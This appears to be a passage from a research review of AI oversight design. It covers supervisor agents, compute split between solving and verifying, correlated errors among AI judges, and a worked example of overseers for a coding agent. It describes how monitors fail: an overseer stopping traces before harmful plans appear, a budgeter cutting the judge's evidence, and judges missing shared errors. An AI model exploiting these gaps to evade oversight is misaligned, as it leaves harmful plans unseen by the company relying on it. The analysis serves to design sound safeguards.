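In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SupervisorAgent, which watches a team of AI agents. A simple filter, which doesn't use a language model, calls SupervisorAgent when an agent hits an error, gets stuck in a loop or receives more than 3,000 characters from a tool. SupervisorAgent can then approve the step, add advice, replace the tool's output with a corrected or shorter version, or have another agent check a fact. It can't end a run, so it affects compute only by steering the agents and shortening what they read.

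Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to an existing agent framework, Smolagent. The savings in the table already account for the tokens SupervisorAgent itself used, which made up about 15% of the supervised system's total on GAIA, the test for general assistants.

| Benchmark | Score without SupervisorAgent | Score with it | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 50.9% | 50.9% | 29.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 92.1% | 92.7% | 23.7% |
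| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 74.3% | 75.5% | 9.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 6.6% |
| DROP (reading) | 81.1% | 79.8% | 5.6% |

They also removed its functions one at a time on GAIA. When it no longer shortened long outputs, the token saving fell to 16.0%. The success rate fell to 47.9% without error correction and to 48.5% without advice. Each of those drops is only four or five tasks out of about 165, so they are weaker evidence than the token savings.

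SupervisorAgent increased the average time for a GAIA task from 234 seconds to 321, and almost all of the delay came from shortening long outputs. A combined overseer may be faster than two components that each read the trace, but it can still slow the system down.

The shortening also removes evidence. In one example, SupervisorAgent cut a report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the agents read the short version instead of the original. A company that used such an overseer for safety would need to keep the originals where the overseer couldn't edit them. These experiments directly test an overseer that judges other agents and influences their compute, but they measured only task success and cost.

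### Dividing compute between solving and checking

A judge might also know best where more compute would help. But checking uses compute too, and a judge isn't necessarily good at deciding how much checking is worthwhile.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared two uses of a fixed budget. A model could write many solutions and take the most common answer, or write fewer and check each one several times in writing. With S solutions, V checks of each, and checks that are r times as long as a solution, the total compute is

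S × (1 + rV).

If a check is twice as long as a solution, generating eight solutions and checking each one four times uses as much compute as generating 72 solutions without checks. On competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, checking needed eight times as much compute to match voting. To beat voting's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much.

Checking became worthwhile with larger budgets, but the best number of solutions grew faster (as C^0.57, where C is total compute) than the best number of checks per solution (as C^0.39). A tenfold budget would therefore call for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. When compute is scarce, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) favours verifiers that give a score without writing out their reasoning, which leaves more compute for solutions.

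Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows why more attempts can't make up for a poor verifier. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance that its choice is right can't exceed

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If p is 40%, t is 90% and f is 30%, the limit is 67%. Further attempts only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something.

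More checking doesn't always help. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, and using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference. On GPQA, the same change raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each software problem, filtering its work through a verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct work and there was no second attempt to replace it.

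Iyengar's method, SPLIT, is in effect a separate budgeter. It measures the verifier's errors on a small labelled sample, then decides how much to rely on the verifier and divides the budget accordingly. SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

Knowledge of where compute helps can also come from outside the judge. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), using records of a related model's past attempts raised the share of hard problems solved from 14% to 27%. These records mattered more than the choice among four allocation policies. But the gain required a verifier that rarely accepted wrong answers, so budgeting well still depended on accurate judging.

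Compute saved by stopping early can also be used for checking. In *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025), stopping early without a verifier cut token use on a set of Chinese olympiad problems to 43% of normal, but accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding the verifier restored the lost accuracy. On AIME 2024, stopping early and verifying together raised accuracy from 56.6% to 73.3%. These results all concern correct answers and don't show how much checking a rare harmful plan would justify.

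### Four arrangements for the coding agent

The company with the coding agent could divide judging and budgeting in several ways. As before, stopping a task halfway saves 5 units, but any harmful plan then goes ahead unseen and causes a loss of 1,000 units. Of the 20 harmful plans expected, 18 are in the 200 tasks that handle passwords. Suppose that every reader recognises the harmful plans it reads, and that the component controlling stopping stops every task it can, as it might if it were rewarded only for savings.

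**One overseer with full power** uses the least compute, because it avoids a second reading and any disagreement between components. But it can stop a trace before the evidence appears, and nobody else checks its decision. If it stops everything, it saves 5,000 units and misses all 20 plans. A well-trained overseer might stop only the 800 ordinary tasks, which would save 4,000 units and miss two plans, but the company would be relying entirely on that training. The company would also lose its safety check if it later removed the overseer to save time, a risk that ChatGPT's router illustrated.

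**One overseer with a fixed minimum of scrutiny.** Software outside the overseer runs every password task to the end, whatever the overseer decides. The overseer may stop other tasks or escalate any task to a stronger model or a person. The fixed minimum prevents premature stops where the company expects danger, but gives up 1,000 units of possible savings. The overseer still saves 4,000 units, but misses two plans. The company may also be wrong about where the danger lies. If all 1,000 tasks carried the same 2% risk, the overseer would miss 16 plans.

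The company can let the overseer decide when to escalate a case, because escalation adds scrutiny, although it also uses compute or somebody's time. Escalation helps only if the next judge makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models such as Jev and ordinary language models tended to make the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

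In this design, a budgeter sees compute use and progress, while a separate judge reads the whole trace and gets no reward for saving compute. This removes the conflict of interest behind the economists' finding that a supervisor's reports can become worthless when she controls the worker's pay. But the judge can read only what the budgeter lets the overseen model write, so if the budgeter stops every task halfway, even a perfect judge misses all 20 plans.

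The judge therefore needs the power to veto a stop. With unlimited vetoes and no reason to save compute, it might let every task finish, so suppose the company limits it to 200 vetoes. If it uses them on the password tasks, two plans still get through. If the budgeter uses half a unit of compute per task to assess progress, the company saves 3,500 units. Unlike a fixed list of risky tasks, the judge can respond to warning signs in the first half of any trace.

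Separating the two roles also creates an information gap. Rauba and colleagues point out that limited context windows leave each agent with information that its supervisor lacks. The budgeter may not know why the judge is worried, so the system needs a rule that the judge's veto takes priority whether or not the budgeter agrees.

A third party can check a combined overseer by choosing a random 10% of the tasks it stopped, having the agent finish them, and reading the results. This prevents the overseer from hiding its mistakes indefinitely, but most of the harm still happens before anyone corrects the rule. If the overseer stops everything, the third party has 100 tasks finished and finds about two of the 20 plans. By the earlier audit calculation, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. Finishing the tasks uses 500 units, and reading them uses another 100 if each full trace takes one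 unit to read.

| Arrangement | Units saved | Plans missed | Savings minus harm | Plans missed if all tasks are equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 5,000 | 20 | −15,000 | 20 |
| Fixed minimum | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 16 |
| Separate judge with 200 vetoes | 3,500 | 2 | 1,500 | 16, or fewer if there are early warning signs |
| Sampled overseer | 4,400 | 18 | −13,600 | 18 |

None of the studies compares these arrangements, so the table shows only what follows from the assumptions. On those assumptions, control over the minimum scrutiny matters more than whether one component or two handle judging and budgeting. A separate judge without a veto would miss as many plans as the overseer with full power.

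Combining a fixed minimum with sampling looks like the best starting point. The company could finish all 200 password tasks and a random 80 of the other 800. It would save 3,520 units after subtracting the third party's reading, and miss about 1.8 harmful plans. The sample would also test the company's estimate of the risk in ordinary tasks. The chance of finding at least one harmful plan among the 80 would be 18% if that estimate was right, and 80% if ordinary tasks were as dangerous as password tasks.

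A separate budgeter becomes more useful when developers need to train a system to save compute, because they can reward the budgeter for savings without giving the judge the same incentive.

### A spending limit outside the critic's control

*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a limit that the judging model can't change. The system first chooses a set of models that fits a budget, then how they will work together. In one layout, some models produce an answer and a critic audits it without doing any of the task itself. The critic sends its objections back for revision until it accepts the answer or the work reaches a preset budget limit.

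BAMAS achieved accuracy comparable to that of three other multi-agent systems while cutting costs by up to 86%. That saving comes from the whole system, including its choice of cheaper models and simpler layouts, so it doesn't show how much the budget limit itself contributed.

The limit prevents a critic from requiring revisions forever, but the critic can still end the work too soon by accepting it. A company worried about this would also need a minimum requirement outside the critic's control, such as a rule that the critic can't accept code until it has received the results of an independent test.

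### Are two copies of the same model really separate?

Two models with the same weights or training may not be independent, because the judge may repeat the mistakes of the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this objection. Six models checked answers to questions about medical images, and each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh conversation that hid who had written them.

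A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's. If a model accepted half of another model's wrong answers, these ratios would mean it accepted about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

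*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. The researchers measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share that were right without a verifier. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and generally largest when the verifier came from another family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

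But copies of one model can still do useful checking if they have different tasks and evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model check ten of its own attempts at long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and code. One copy investigated claims the attempts disagreed on, while another looked for errors in claims the attempts shared. Both could inspect the source files and run calculations. A third copy weighed their findings.

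Choosing among the attempts this way improved average scores over a single attempt by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Revising the chosen attempt raised the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. Selection improved scores only about half as much when the checker had the same files and tools but lacked the separate roles and written checking guides. The full method uses far more compute than a single attempt, so the comparison doesn't show that it is the best use of a fixed budget.

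The checks against source files mattered because agreement between attempts was not a reliable sign that a value was correct. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values that all ten Opus attempts agreed on were wrong.

### What independence would require

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't ensure that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

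Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three leading judges carried about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Adding five smaller open models to a group of six leading ones raised its value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, so greater independence didn't guarantee better decisions.

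Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why accuracy can matter more than using a different family. If two overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. If the new model accepted 25% of false claims, shared errors would rise to 9.5%. Keeping the original pair's correlation but halving one overseer's error rate would lower shared errors to 6.3%.

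Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. The models judged fixed claims instead of each other's work, so errors in real oversight may overlap more.

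A company should therefore measure how independent the judge and budgeter are on its own tasks, including some with planted harmful plans. It should check how often the judge misses a plan in the tasks that the budgeter would stop, because a low overall error rate could hide failures there. The judge should also receive test results and records of the agent's actions directly, since a summary from the budgeter could leave out evidence the budgeter ignored.

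The judge and the budgeter need separate rewards as well as separate instructions. If developers have trained a model to save compute, a second copy may keep that tendency even when told to act as an independent judge. The budgeter must also be unable to shorten the judge's input, delay its review or replace the judge after an unwelcome verdict.

The company can detect some shared errors without labelled examples. Gorbett and colleagues present each overseer with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both overseers accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error, so the company still needs some cases where it knows the truth.
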